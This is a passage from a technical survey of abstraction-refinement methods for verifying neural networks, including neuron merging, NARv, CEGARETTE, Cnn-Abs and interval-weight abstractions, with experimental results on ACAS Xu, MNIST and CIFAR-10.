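One split may not be enough to remove a given counterexample, but the loop always ends. All the merging happens before the first query, and after that the tool only splits. There are finitely many neurons to split off, so in the worst case every group is reduced to a single neuron. The abstract network then computes the same function as the original and has no spurious counterexamples. The method is therefore sound and complete as long as the verifier it calls is. In that worst case, however, the verifier has to check a network that may have four times as many hidden neurons as the original, which it could have checked directly.

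### Experiments on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues built their method around Marabou, a verifier that is sound and complete for ReLU networks. They compared their method with Marabou alone on two sets of queries, with a limit of 20 hours per query.

The first set had 90 queries, which checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The two properties came from an existing list written with the help of domain experts.

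The second set had 900 robustness queries, from 20 input points for each network. Elboher and colleagues chose points where the best advisory scored much lower than the runner-up, and asked whether changing each input by at most 0.1 could make the runner-up the best.

| | 90 property queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
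| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Average size of final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The best evidence for the method comes from the property queries, where abstraction cut the median runtime from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes and solved 23 more queries. The medians cover only queries that both tools solved.

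The robustness results are more mixed. Abstraction was hundreds of times faster at the median but failed on 88 queries that Marabou could solve, and the medians do not reflect those failures. A plausible explanation is that most of these properties held by a wide margin, since the chosen points had a clear winner. A very coarse network is enough to prove such a property, but when it is not, the tool must refine many times, working with a network that preprocessing has enlarged. Running Marabou alongside the abstraction loop and taking whichever answer came first would probably have provided most of the benefits of both.

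An original ACAS Xu network has 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. The average final network was about a third of that size for the robustness queries, but for the property queries it was larger than the original, at 385 neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these larger networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. This is plausible, since preprocessing can bring the total to about 1,210 neurons, so most of the copies must have stayed in groups. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Preprocessing adds many neurons, but before any merging, all the copies of a neuron are active on exactly the same inputs, so copying creates no new activation patterns.

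### Coarse and careful starts

The loop can begin with any amount of merging. The simplest choice is to merge to saturation, until no layer has two neurons of the same type. This leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or at most 24 hidden neurons for an ACAS Xu network.

Elboher and colleagues also tried a more cautious way to build the initial abstraction, which they expected to need less refinement. It samples inputs from the region, then repeatedly merges the pair of neurons whose incoming weights are closest, stopping when the abstract network violates the property at one of the samples. In the worked example, the closest pair is v₁ and v₃, whose incoming weights differ by at most 1. Merging them gives the network with the bound of 34, which proves y ≤ 40 without refinement.

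In the experiments, however, merging to saturation was almost always faster. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because Marabou solves very coarse queries so quickly that the extra rounds add little time. The final networks in the runs that finished had an average of 268.8 neurons, 13% fewer than the original.

Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose that each round adds one neuron, which doubles the verification time. All the rounds together then take less than twice as long as the last one. A careful start could save at most half the total time by skipping the early rounds, but starting with a network even a few neurons larger than necessary would add far more time than that. Skipping the early rounds saves more if verification time grows more slowly. If it takes 20 extra neurons to double the time, a long series of rounds takes about 29 times as long as the last round, so skipping the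 early ones can save most of the total time.

As published, the careful procedure keeps the merge that caused the violation at a sample instead of undoing it, which may also have played a part. Its initial query is therefore certain to return a counterexample, unless the procedure runs out of pairs to merge before a violation occurs. If (1, 0) is among the samples in the worked example, the procedure merges once more after reaching the network with the bound of 34, because that network satisfies the property. The result is 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), the same network that saturation produces.

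Liu and colleagues later got the opposite result when they ran both versions of the tool on robustness queries for ACAS Xu. They used 900 queries at each of four perturbation sizes, with a time limit of one hour instead of 20.

| Perturbation | Solved, saturation | Solved, careful start | Hidden neurons, saturation | Hidden neurons, careful start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 892 | 828 | 860 |
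| 0.02 | 731 | 815 | 824 | 882 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 497 | 784 | 887 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 327 | 684 | 884 |

The sizes are averages over the queries that each version solved, and all of them are more than twice the original 300 hidden neurons. These queries evidently needed much more detail than those of Elboher and colleagues, although the perturbations were smaller. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues checked whether the network's choice of advisory stayed the same, not just whether one rival could overtake it. They may also have used points with narrower margins. When a proof needs most of the detail, saturation discards information that the loop then has to restore piece by piece. Starting from a larger network helps in such cases, but neither starting point is better in general.

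Liu and colleagues attribute the large networks mainly to the fourfold preprocessing. Their tool at most doubles the network and can also replace neurons with constants. It solved at least 881 of the 900 queries at every perturbation size, with an average of 210 to 271 hidden neurons.

### Limits of the method

The speedups on ACAS Xu are relative to a verifier from 2020, and a faster verifier would leave merging less time to save. The annual competition for neural network verifiers uses 186 ACAS Xu queries covering ten properties. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that these queries originally took from seconds to days to verify, and that some runs did not finish. The 2025 competition allowed only 116 seconds per query, to fit the whole set into six hours. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026)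 report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 competition kept the same queries and time limit. In principle, the merging loop could call a modern verifier instead of Marabou. If that verifier settles most queries within such a limit, any benefit from merging would have to come from larger networks.

Merging can also be imprecise, because the rule compares weights directly and the same function can be written with many different weights. Consider y = 4·ReLU(x) + ReLU(4x) with x ≥ 0. Both terms equal 4x, so y = 8x. Merging the two neurons directly gives 5·ReLU(4x), or 20x. If we first rewrite ReLU(4x) as 4·ReLU(x), the merge gives 8·ReLU(x), which is exact. Rescaling neurons before merging can therefore greatly affect how much refinement a proof needs. The merged neuron takes the largest value of each incoming weight, so when there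 are many weights, its output may be much larger than that of any neuron it replaces, unless those neurons' weights are nearly proportional.

The soundness argument also relies on an activation function that never decreases. Liu and colleagues expect their version to work with other non-decreasing functions, such as sigmoid and tanh, but did not test these. Tanh can return negative values, so Step 1 of the argument would need a shift in every layer, not only at the input. Later work replaces the single merged weight with an interval of weights, which removes the need to sort neurons by type.

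An abstract network built this way is specific to one property, because the labels depend on the output y, which encodes the property. If we want to prove a lower bound on y instead of an upper bound, every inc neuron becomes dec and every dec neuron becomes inc, and the merges that took the largest incoming weights must take the smallest. Similarly, a network built to show that advisory j does not overtake advisory i can't be used to show that some other advisory k does not. The tool has to sort and merge the neurons again for each new property, which rules out much of the reuse that structural abstraction can offer.

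## Faster refinement after a spurious counterexample

A spurious counterexample to a merged network is a single input, so running the original and merged networks on it takes almost no time. Comparing the two runs shows how far merging has moved each neuron's value at that input, but not how the neuron behaves elsewhere or whether restoring it will help the proof. Later work tries to choose better what to restore and to reuse some of the verifier's results from the failed attempt. These methods solve more queries, but much of the gain probably doesn't come from the counterexample.

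### Freezing neurons and choosing what to restore

Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, can remove a neuron without merging it. It freezes an inc neuron at its upper bound, or a dec neuron at its lower bound. Either change can only raise the network's output, so the result is still an over-approximation. The frozen neuron is a constant, so the tool adds its contribution to the next layer's biases.

Freezing works well on the three-neuron example from the previous section, y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 4v₃ with both inputs between 0 and 1. Since v₁ never exceeds 1 and v₃ never exceeds 2, freezing both at these values gives 11 + 5·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). This is at most 31, the true maximum, whereas merging all three neurons gave a bound of 48. Freezing v₂ as well would leave only the interval bound, which is also 31 because all three neurons peak at the same input. When neurons peak at different inputs, freezing has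 the same weakness as interval bounds. For example, in ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, freezing either neuron gives a bound of 4 instead of 2.

To build its first abstraction, NARv repeatedly takes the neuron with the lowest estimated value, which is the midpoint of its bounds. It then either freezes that neuron or merges it with another of the same type, choosing the option with the smallest estimated loss. The estimated loss is half the width of the neuron's range for freezing, and depends on how much the incoming weights change for merging. NARv decides when to stop using the same test on sampled inputs as Elboher and colleagues' careful start.

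After a spurious counterexample, NARv scores each abstraction step that it could safely undo. For a frozen neuron, the score is the gap between the constant and the neuron's true value at the counterexample. For a merged neuron, the score compares its value there with the values of the neurons it replaced. NARv undoes the step with the highest score and repeats this until the counterexample is gone, and only then calls the verifier again. Elboher and colleagues' loop splits off one neuron per round, so the verifier can return the same input twice. Avoiding this is an easy gain, since evaluating a network at one input takes far less computation than a verification query. But NARv's score, like Elboher and colleagues', ignores outgoing weights.

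Liu and colleagues tested NARv on robustness queries with a ten-hour limit per query. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network had six hidden layers of 100. The table compares NARv, using Marabou as its verifier, with Marabou alone. An unsolved query counts as ten hours in the average times.

| Network | Perturbation | Solved, Marabou alone | Solved, NARv | Average seconds, Marabou alone | Average seconds, NARv |
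|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (25 queries) | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| | 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 | 972 |
| | 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 | 2,458 |
| | 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 | 8,057 |
| CIFAR-10 (12 queries) | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 8,824 | 1,582 |
| | 0.002 | 4 | 8 | 28,516 | 12,545 |
| | 0.003 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 | 15,242 |
| | 0.004 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 | 15,201 |

Abstraction slowed the easiest MNIST queries but helped with all the harder sets. With another verifier, Planet, NARv solved 21 of the 48 CIFAR-10 queries, while Planet alone solved one. On ACAS Xu, with a perturbation of 0.01, NARv averaged 50 seconds per query, compared with 629 for Elboher and colleagues' tool with the careful start and 1,373 with saturation.

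It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the refinement score, because the experiments compare whole tools and NARv also has lighter preprocessing, a new way to remove neurons and a different first abstraction. Running NARv with the steps to undo chosen at random, instead of by score, would help isolate the score's effect.

### One input or a whole family

A counterexample to a neural network represents only one input, whereas the spurious counterexample in the lock program was a path representing every run that followed it, whatever the starting value of `new`. The predicate `new = old` ruled out that path and every longer path with the same flaw.

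Splitting a merged neuron usually removes more than one violating point, because it lowers the output, or leaves it unchanged, at every input. But it may not remove all the neighbouring violations. Suppose the property in the three-neuron example is y ≤ 38, and the verifier returns the input (0.9, 0), where the fully merged network outputs 43.2. Elboher and colleagues' rule splits off v₁, which lowers the output to 35.1 and removes the counterexample. However, the refined network still outputs 39 at (1, 0), so the verifier can return that input in the next round. Along the edge where x₂ = 0, the split moves the start of the violations from x₁ = 0.79 to x₁ = 0.97. This removes most of them, but the loop needs another round to remove the rest.

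A verifier establishes facts about whole regions of inputs while it searches. For example, it may split on the sign of a neuron's input and prove that no network input in one of the branches causes a violation. The basic loop discards these facts when it refines the network.

### Keeping facts from a failed search

*Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* describes a way to carry such facts over to the next network. Suppose the verifier finds no violation when a merged inc neuron m is active (has a positive input), but finds a spurious one when m is inactive. The tool then splits m back into neurons u and v. It can now conclude that the refined network has no violation with u and v both active:

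1. Under the merge rule, the input to m is at least as large as the inputs to u and v. If u and v are active somewhere, m is active there too.
2. The abstract network's output is at least as high as the refined network's. If the refined network violates the property at that input, so does the abstract one.
3. The verifier has already ruled out any violation with m active.

The tool stores this as a logical clause, "u is inactive or v is inactive". When the new search makes u active, it can set v to inactive without exploring the case where v is active. For dec neurons, active and inactive swap roles, so if there is no violation with m inactive, u and v cannot both be inactive in a violation.

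The tool could draw a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. By step 1, m is active whenever u or v is active. The verifier could therefore require both u and v to be inactive, which rules out three of the four combinations instead of one.

The verifier derives most of these facts deep inside a search, after fixing the signs of other neurons. A fact applies in the new search only if the verifier has made the same choices for the earlier layers and for the other neurons in the same layer. Every inc neuron in the later layers must also be active, and every dec neuron there inactive. These conditions probably rule out many facts. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the basic loop can call any verifier without modification.

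The experiments used 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, 900 on robustness and 180 on safety properties, with a two-hour limit. The baseline was Elboher and colleagues' merging loop.

| | With residual reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | 102 | 125 |
| Queries solved faster | 188 | 119 |
| Queries only this version solved | 28 | 5 |
| Average search states visited | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The search was 21.5% smaller on average, but keeping track of the facts took 82 of the average 885 seconds. There was also little to save, because a search that visits seven states can skip only a few (see the averages in the last row). Residual reasoning might help more on queries with larger search trees, where each skipped branch can contain thousands of cases.

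This tool undoes its merges in reverse order so that the clauses remain valid. It uses the counterexample only to check whether the violation is genuine, not to choose which neuron to restore.

### Tightening the property with the network

Cohen and colleagues try to prevent spurious counterexamples instead of learning from them. Merging raises the output, so if a tool can show that the output has risen by at least d everywhere, it can raise the property's limit from c to c + d. Proving that the abstract network's output stays below c + d then proves that the original's stays below c. Their tool, CEGARETTE, calculates d from an upper bound u on the original network's output and a lower bound ℓ on the abstract network's output. If ℓ is greater than u, d = ℓ − u. Otherwise d is zero and the property doesn't change.

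This removes the false alarm in the example from the previous section, where x lies between 20 and 21 and the limit is 800. The original output is at most 714 and the merged output is at least 1,400, so d = 686 and the new limit is 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the proof needs no refinement.

But the bound of 714 already proves that y ≤ 800, so the proof was complete before the tool used the merged network. The same is true of every proof that relies on a raised limit. The merged network's output is never below ℓ, so it can stay within c + ℓ − u only if u ≤ c, in which case u alone proves the property. If u is greater than c, the raised limit is below ℓ and every input violates it. Tightening calculated this way can therefore help only with properties that a bound on the original network already proves.

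The experiments fit this explanation. Cohen and colleagues tried three ways of computing the bounds on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, with a two-hour limit. With interval bounds, which are the loosest, CEGARETTE finished 397 queries, exactly as many as the merging loop without tightening. With symbolic bounds, which keep track of how neurons depend on the inputs, it finished 851. The full comparison, using symbolic bounds, also included three small MNIST networks with 144 to 320 hidden neurons and a limit of three days:

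| | Finished, merging loop | Finished, CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 |
| MNIST, 144 hidden neurons | 396 | 576 |
| MNIST, 320 hidden neurons | 230 | 718 |
| MNIST, 224 hidden neurons | 595 | 529 |
| Total | 1,618 | 2,674 |

Cohen and colleagues attribute the increase to fewer spurious counterexamples. Among queries that both tools solved, CEGARETTE needed fewer refinement steps in 469 cases and the merging loop in 80. On ACAS Xu, however, the merging loop needed fewer steps in 73 cases and CEGARETTE in only 2. A tool that compared u with c before building an abstract network would presumably have achieved most of the improvement with less computation.

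Tightening the property could still be useful with a better estimate of d. In the example, the merged network outputs 70x and the original 34x, so the difference at any one input is 36x, which is at least 720. A bound on this difference can be useful even when u is too high to prove the property, but a tool has to analyze the two networks together to compute it.

### Convolutional networks and the number of rounds

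In a convolutional network, many neurons depend only on a small patch of the previous layer. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) presents Cnn-Abs, a tool that exploits this. It picks a layer, computes lower and upper bounds for its neurons, and cuts their incoming connections. Each of these neurons becomes an input that can take any value within its bounds. Earlier neurons that no longer have a path to the output are removed, and there can be many of them when the patches are small. In a fully connected network, cutting off a few neurons would remove almost no others.

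The abstraction loses the relations between neurons. If h₀ and h₁ both equal x, with x between −1 and 1, then h₀ − h₁ is always zero. Once h₁ is free, the difference can be as large as 2. This bound is enough to prove a limit of 5 but not a limit of 1. To refine the abstraction, Cnn-Abs reconnects neurons in order of importance.

Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five measures of a neuron's importance, such as its closeness to the centre of the image and its average value on test images of the same class. None of them uses the spurious counterexample. In a test on 100 MNIST images, with a random order as a control, the choice of measure made little difference to performance. This is some evidence against the assumption that choosing the right neuron matters most, although a measure based on the counterexample might have done better.

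The main experiment ran 900 robustness queries on three MNIST networks of about 2,700 to 4,600 neurons, with a one-hour limit. Cnn-Abs with Marabou solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone, and its average running time was 15.7% lower on the queries both solved. The improvement came from queries where the property held, including 61 that Cnn-Abs proved but Marabou alone ran out of time on. The two performed about equally where the property was false.

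The sizes of the final networks help explain the difference. Cnn-Abs mostly finished on a small network after few refinement steps when the property held, but it often had to restore the whole original network when the property was false. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that "slow, gradual refinement is ineffective".

A coarse network has many violations that the original lacks, and the verifier returns whichever it finds first. Even if a genuine violation exists, the loop may have to remove many false ones before the verifier returns it. A quick search for genuine violations before or during the loop would avoid much of this work, and Cohen and colleagues mention later research that uses adversarial attacks for this search.

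Averages can hide this kind of split. NARv's final networks on ACAS Xu averaged 70% to 90% of the original size, which could mean that most proofs needed most of the network, or that some finished early while others refined almost back to the original network. A time limit on the abstract queries would save users a lot of time in the second case but little in the first.

### Checkable proofs and provable explanations

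Recent work applies the abstraction-refinement loop to new tasks more than it improves the use of counterexamples. One exception is Li and colleagues' splitting rule, which uses the counterexample to choose which case split to make instead of which merge to undo.

Verifiers can have bugs, so it helps to have a proof that a separate program can check. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose combining a proof that the property holds for the abstract network with a proof that this network over-approximates the original. The refinement loop generates proofs only after a round succeeds, so failed rounds don't make the proof longer. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be shorter because smaller networks need fewer case splits, but they had not yet run experiments.

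*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses abstraction refinement to explain a network's decisions about images. Here, an explanation is a set of pixels that is sufficient for the decision, meaning that the predicted class stays the same if those pixels keep their values and all the others change by at most ε. It is minimal if removing any single pixel would make it insufficient.

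The standard way to find one starts with all the pixels and tries to free them one at a time, asking a verifier each time whether the remaining set is still sufficient. A 784-pixel MNIST image therefore takes 784 queries. Bassan and colleagues run each query on a merged network first:

1. If the set is sufficient for the merged network, it is sufficient for the original, and the pixel can be freed.
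2. If not, the tool tries the counterexample on the original network. If the class really changes, the pixel has to stay in the explanation.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, the tool enlarges the merged network and asks again.

The merged network starts with 10% of the original neurons and grows by ten percentage points at a time. The tool uses the counterexample to decide whether to refine, but not to choose which neurons to restore. It starts the query for the next pixel at the network size that last succeeded, because the queries get harder as more pixels become free.

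The tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. The times are averages over 100 images. The explanation sizes come from runs with a time limit, after which the tool returned the smallest explanation it had reached.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds, original network only | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Average seconds, with abstraction | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |
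| Time limit in seconds | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pixels in the explanation, original network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels in the explanation, with abstraction | 204 | 308 | 231 |

The tool decided most pixels on the smaller networks. The task suits abstraction because it consists of hundreds of related queries, many of them easy enough for a coarse network to answer, and only the rest need the larger networks. Two common heuristic methods, Anchors and SIS, do not check sufficiency with a verifier, and at most a quarter of their explanations were sufficient.

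Gradual refinement reduced explanation size much less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a merged network fixed at 90% of the original size gave explanations of 311 pixels, compared with 308 from the full procedure in the same time. On MNIST, the best fixed size, 50%, gave explanations of 286 pixels, compared with 204 with refinement.

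## Merged networks with interval weights

Elboher and colleagues' merge rule keeps only the largest or the smallest weight from each group, so it works only when the safe direction of error is known in advance. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2019), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, keep the whole range of weights instead. Their merged network bounds every output from both sides, so the same network can be used to check several properties. However, the bounds can be very loose.

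### The merge rule

In an interval neural network, each weight and bias is a range, such as [−1, 1]. To run the network, we choose a number from every range and compute as usual. Different choices can give different outputs, so each input has a set of possible outputs. The interval network over-approximates the original network if, for every input, some choice reproduces the original's output. That choice may differ from one input to the next.

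Suppose we merge a group A of neurons in one layer into a single neuron, and a group B in the next layer into another. If A has n neurons, and the weights from A to B lie between w_min and w_max, the weight between the two merged neurons has the range [n·w_min, n·w_max]. The bias of the neuron that replaces B ranges from the smallest to the largest bias in B.

The factor n is needed because one merged neuron replaces n neurons. Suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and all its weights are 1. For the input 1, both hidden neurons output 1, so the final output is 2. If we merge the hidden neurons without the factor, every range contains only the number 1, and the output is 1. Doubling the outgoing weight gives the correct output of 2.

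In a larger example from the paper, two source neurons feed into two target neurons, with weights 7 and 10 into one target and 8 and 11 into the other. Merging the sources gives the ranges [14, 20] and [16, 22]. Merging the targets then gives [14, 22], the smallest range that contains both.

### Soundness through averages

The proof of soundness shows that each merged neuron can take the average value of the neurons it replaces. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, later gave a version that works through the layers in order:

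1. Suppose the source neurons have values v₁, …, vₙ with average v̄, and weights w₁, …, wₙ to some target. The target should receive Σwᵢvᵢ, so the merged connection needs a weight w with w·v̄ = Σwᵢvᵢ. This gives w = n·(Σwᵢvᵢ / Σvᵢ). If no value is negative, the fraction is a weighted average of the wᵢ, so w lies between n·w_min and n·w_max. (If all the values are zero, any w will do.)
2. The merged target must output the average of its group's outputs. By mixing the weights and biases of the group's members, it can receive any sum between the smallest and the largest in the group. ReLU is continuous, so one of these sums produces the average output.
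3. The method never merges input or output neurons, so at both ends of the network the average is simply the neuron's own value.

In the example with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, suppose the sources have the values 1 and 3. The targets then receive 7 + 30 = 37 and 8 + 33 = 41. The average source value is 2, so the merged connection needs weights of 18.5 and 20.5 to reproduce these sums, and 19.5 to reproduce their average. All three weights lie in the interval [14, 22].

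Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging step for all real numbers, but it can fail when the values have different signs. With values 1 and −1 and weights 1 and 0, the weighted sum is 1 and the average of the values is 0, so no weight w multiplied by the average gives the sum. Their proof divides by the average, but requiring a nonzero average wouldn't fix the step. With values 3 and −1 and the same weights, the weighted sum is 3 and the average is 1, so w would have to be 3, which is outside the range [0, 2].

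The theorem still holds for ReLU networks because hidden values are never negative. Negative inputs don't invalidate the merge, because the inputs themselves are not merged. In ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), for example, merging gives an incoming range of [−1, 1] and an outgoing range of [2, 4], so the output lies between 0 and 4|x|. This range includes the true value for every x, whereas the one-sided rule failed for negative x. But for x between −1 and 2, the upper bound is 8, twice the bound from plain interval arithmetic on the original network.

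### Solving the merged network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal find the range of an output by translating the interval network into a mixed integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They eliminate the weights because treating a weight w as a variable would make the problem nonlinear, since w is multiplied by another variable, the neuron's value v. They can do this when v is not negative, because the product w·v then ranges from w_min·v to w_max·v.

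Let L be the sum at a neuron with every weight and bias at its lower end, and U the sum with all of them at their upper ends. The neuron's output h and a variable q, which is 0 or 1, must satisfy four constraints:

- h ≥ L
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ U + M·q
- h ≤ M·(1 − q)

M is a constant larger than any sum that can occur. If q = 0, the last constraint has no effect, and h is nonnegative and lies between L and U. If q = 1, h must be 0, which is possible only if L is not positive. The solver maximizes and then minimizes each output under these constraints. Merging reduces the number of q variables and therefore the number of cases to search.

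These constraints are wrong for negative inputs. With a weight range of [−1, 1] and an input of −1, L is 1 and U is −1, so no value of h satisfies them, and the solver would exclude all of the network's behavior at that input. In *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) fix this for any network by replacing each input x with two non-negative values, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose difference is x. This adds a layer with twice as many neurons as inputs, which is a lot for images. If the inputs have known bounds, shifting them to be non-negative takes less computation.

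### How tight the bounds are

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal report results for one ACAS Xu network and say that several others behaved similarly. They merged its neurons into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons, using 30 random partitions for each size. These numbers are presumably per layer, since the network's six hidden layers need at least six neurons in total.

The commercial solver Gurobi never finished on the original network. On the merged networks, solving took most of the total time, and solving time rose steeply as the networks grew. The upper bound on the output fell sharply over the first few increases in size. The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is uninformative because the paper's definition also applies a ReLU to the outputs.

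With only two abstract neurons, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on the partition, so the choice of groups matters. The experiment does not show how good the best bounds are, because there was no exact range to compare them with and the paper does not test whether any of the bounds would prove a safety property.

The three-neuron network from the section on one-sided merging also shows how much the result depends on the partition. Its output is y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 4v₃, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true maximum of y is 31.

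| Neurons merged | Upper bound, one-sided rule | Upper bound, interval weights |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂ and v₃ | 48 | 60 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 40 | 48 |
| v₂ and v₃ | 39 | 43 |
| v₁ and v₃ | 34 | 36 |

Interval weights give a looser upper bound in every row. When all three neurons merge, the interval rule multiplies the largest outgoing weight by three, which gives 15, whereas the one-sided rule's sum is 12. But the interval network also gives a lower bound. At the input (1, 0), it limits y to between 9 and 60.

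Manino and colleagues compared interval networks with other abstractions on an ACAS Xu network, an MNIST classifier, a network that processes machine sounds and one that detects people in photographs. They sampled 10,000 inputs at each of several distances from a chosen input and recorded the largest gap between the bounds and the true output. Both interval networks and Elboher and colleagues' one-sided merging had "extremely large over-approximation margins". The test somewhat disadvantaged interval networks because it merged random pairs of neurons and evaluated the networks in interval arithmetic, which gives looser bounds than choosing a single value for each neuron.

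Their own method, GINNACER, was several orders of magnitude tighter. It makes the abstraction exact at one chosen input by rewriting the network so that every ReLU is inactive there, and it allows only merges that keep the merged ReLU inactive at that input. For ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) and the chosen input 2, the identity ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x) lets us rewrite the function as x + ReLU(−x) + 2·ReLU(−x). The two ReLUs are now identical, so merging them into 3·ReLU(−x) loses nothing, and the upper bound is exact for every x. GINNACER's lower bound leaves out the ReLU, which gives x, and this is exact for positive x but too low for negative x. Because it must be exact at one input, GINNACER also can't merge as many neurons as the other methods.

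### Other weight domains and activation functions

Giving each weight its own range discards any relation between weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur generalize the method so that a layer's weights can be any set of matrices from a suitable family, such as octagons, which can also limit the sum or difference of two weights, or polyhedra, which allow any linear inequalities.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's running example has two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and three outputs: the sum of the two neurons, the first neuron alone and the second alone. After the neurons merge, the outgoing weights are a mixture of (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2). As intervals, these weights become 2, [0, 2] and [0, 2], so the second and third outputs can both be 0 while the first is positive. An octagon can also include the constraint that the last two weights add up to 2, so the first output always equals the sum of the other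 two. They did not measure whether this extra precision is worth the extra computation. The solver would also need a different encoding, because the one above treats each weight separately.

They proved that merging is sound if the activation function meets two conditions:

- It never returns a negative number.
- For any list of inputs, some number between the smallest and the largest input gives the average of their outputs. Every continuous function has this property.

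The method is unsound for some network and some choice of groups if the activation function can return both positive and negative numbers or lacks the averaging property. Leaky ReLU can return both because it returns half its input, instead of 0, when the input is negative. With x = 1 in the running example, the original network's hidden values are 1 and −0.5, and its outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged network has a single hidden value and no negative outgoing weights, so its outputs cannot have different signs.

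A function that returns x for x ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise breaks the second condition. With x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the first output is 1. The merged neuron can output only 0 or 1, and the outgoing weight doubles this to 0 or 2, so the merged network cannot produce 1.

Both problems can be fixed. If the activation function has a jump, the abstract network can allow every value in the gap. If the function never falls below −C, we can add C to each hidden value and subtract its effect in the next layer. Tanh never falls below −1, so C = 1 always works. But the shift loosens the bounds, because the weight ranges now multiply the added constant too. If we shift the Leaky ReLU example by 0.5, the second output at x = 0 can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although its true value is 0.

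*Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab* (Meyer, 2024) describes another approach to tanh, a merging rule for increasing functions that satisfy f(−z) = −f(z). It comes from a group that has worked on this kind of merging since *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification* (Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, 2022). The incoming weights become ranges, but each outgoing weight is the sum of the absolute values of the original weights. Because of the function's symmetry, a negative outgoing weight can be made positive by reversing the signs of the incoming weights. The positive weights can then be used to average the neurons' values, so those values do not have to be non-negative. With several outgoing connections, each one may need a different average, so the merged neuron needs a range of values.

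Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal left open the separate problem of solving an interval network with smooth activation functions. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) gives a partial solution, developed for memory faults that alter stored weights. Sigmoid is always positive, so a linear lower bound for the smallest weight and a linear upper bound for the largest enclose the results for all weights in between. Tanh changes sign at zero, so it needs separate cases.

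*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) avoids interval weights by putting the error into the biases. The method computes bounds on every neuron for the given input region, then removes neurons whose values barely change there. If a neuron stays between 0.98 and 1 and has an outgoing weight of 3, removing it adds the interval [2.94, 3] to the next neuron's bias. This works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, but a new input region generally requires a new reduction.

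### Refining an interval network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, Sotoudeh and Thakur, and Manino and colleagues each build a single abstraction and do not refine it. Manino and colleagues think that abstractions valid for all inputs must become tighter before CEGAR loops based on them can become mainstream. As of 2024, Meyer still listed combining the group's interval networks with its method for computing output ranges as future work.

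The averaging proof does suggest how a loop could use a spurious counterexample. The solver returns an input and its choice of weights, and the proof gives the weights that would have reproduced the original output. The loop could compare the two sets of weights to find where the abstraction went wrong.

Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 40 for the three-neuron network with all three neurons merged. The solver returns the input (1, 0), with an incoming weight of 4, an outgoing weight of 15 and an output of 60. At that input, the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, which average about 2.3. Reproducing the true output of 31 would take an incoming weight of 2.3 and an outgoing weight of 13.3, so most of the error comes from the incoming weight. Splitting off v₂, the neuron furthest from the average, lowers the bound to 36, which completes the proof. If we used Elboher and colleagues' score,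 we would split off v₁ instead, which would leave a bound of 43 and require another round.

This comparison needs only one run of the original network, but it may work less well in deep networks, where the solver can combine small deviations in many layers so no single merge accounts for much of the error.

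## Merging neurons that behave alike on data

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal chose at random which neurons to merge in their interval networks. An obvious improvement is to merge neurons that behave similarly, which are easiest to find by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the neurons' outputs. Merging them makes the network much smaller and changes few of its answers on inputs like the samples, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the inputs between the samples. The first attempt to prove such a guarantee contains two errors, and a later method that is sound relies on something other than similarity.

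### Clustering activations

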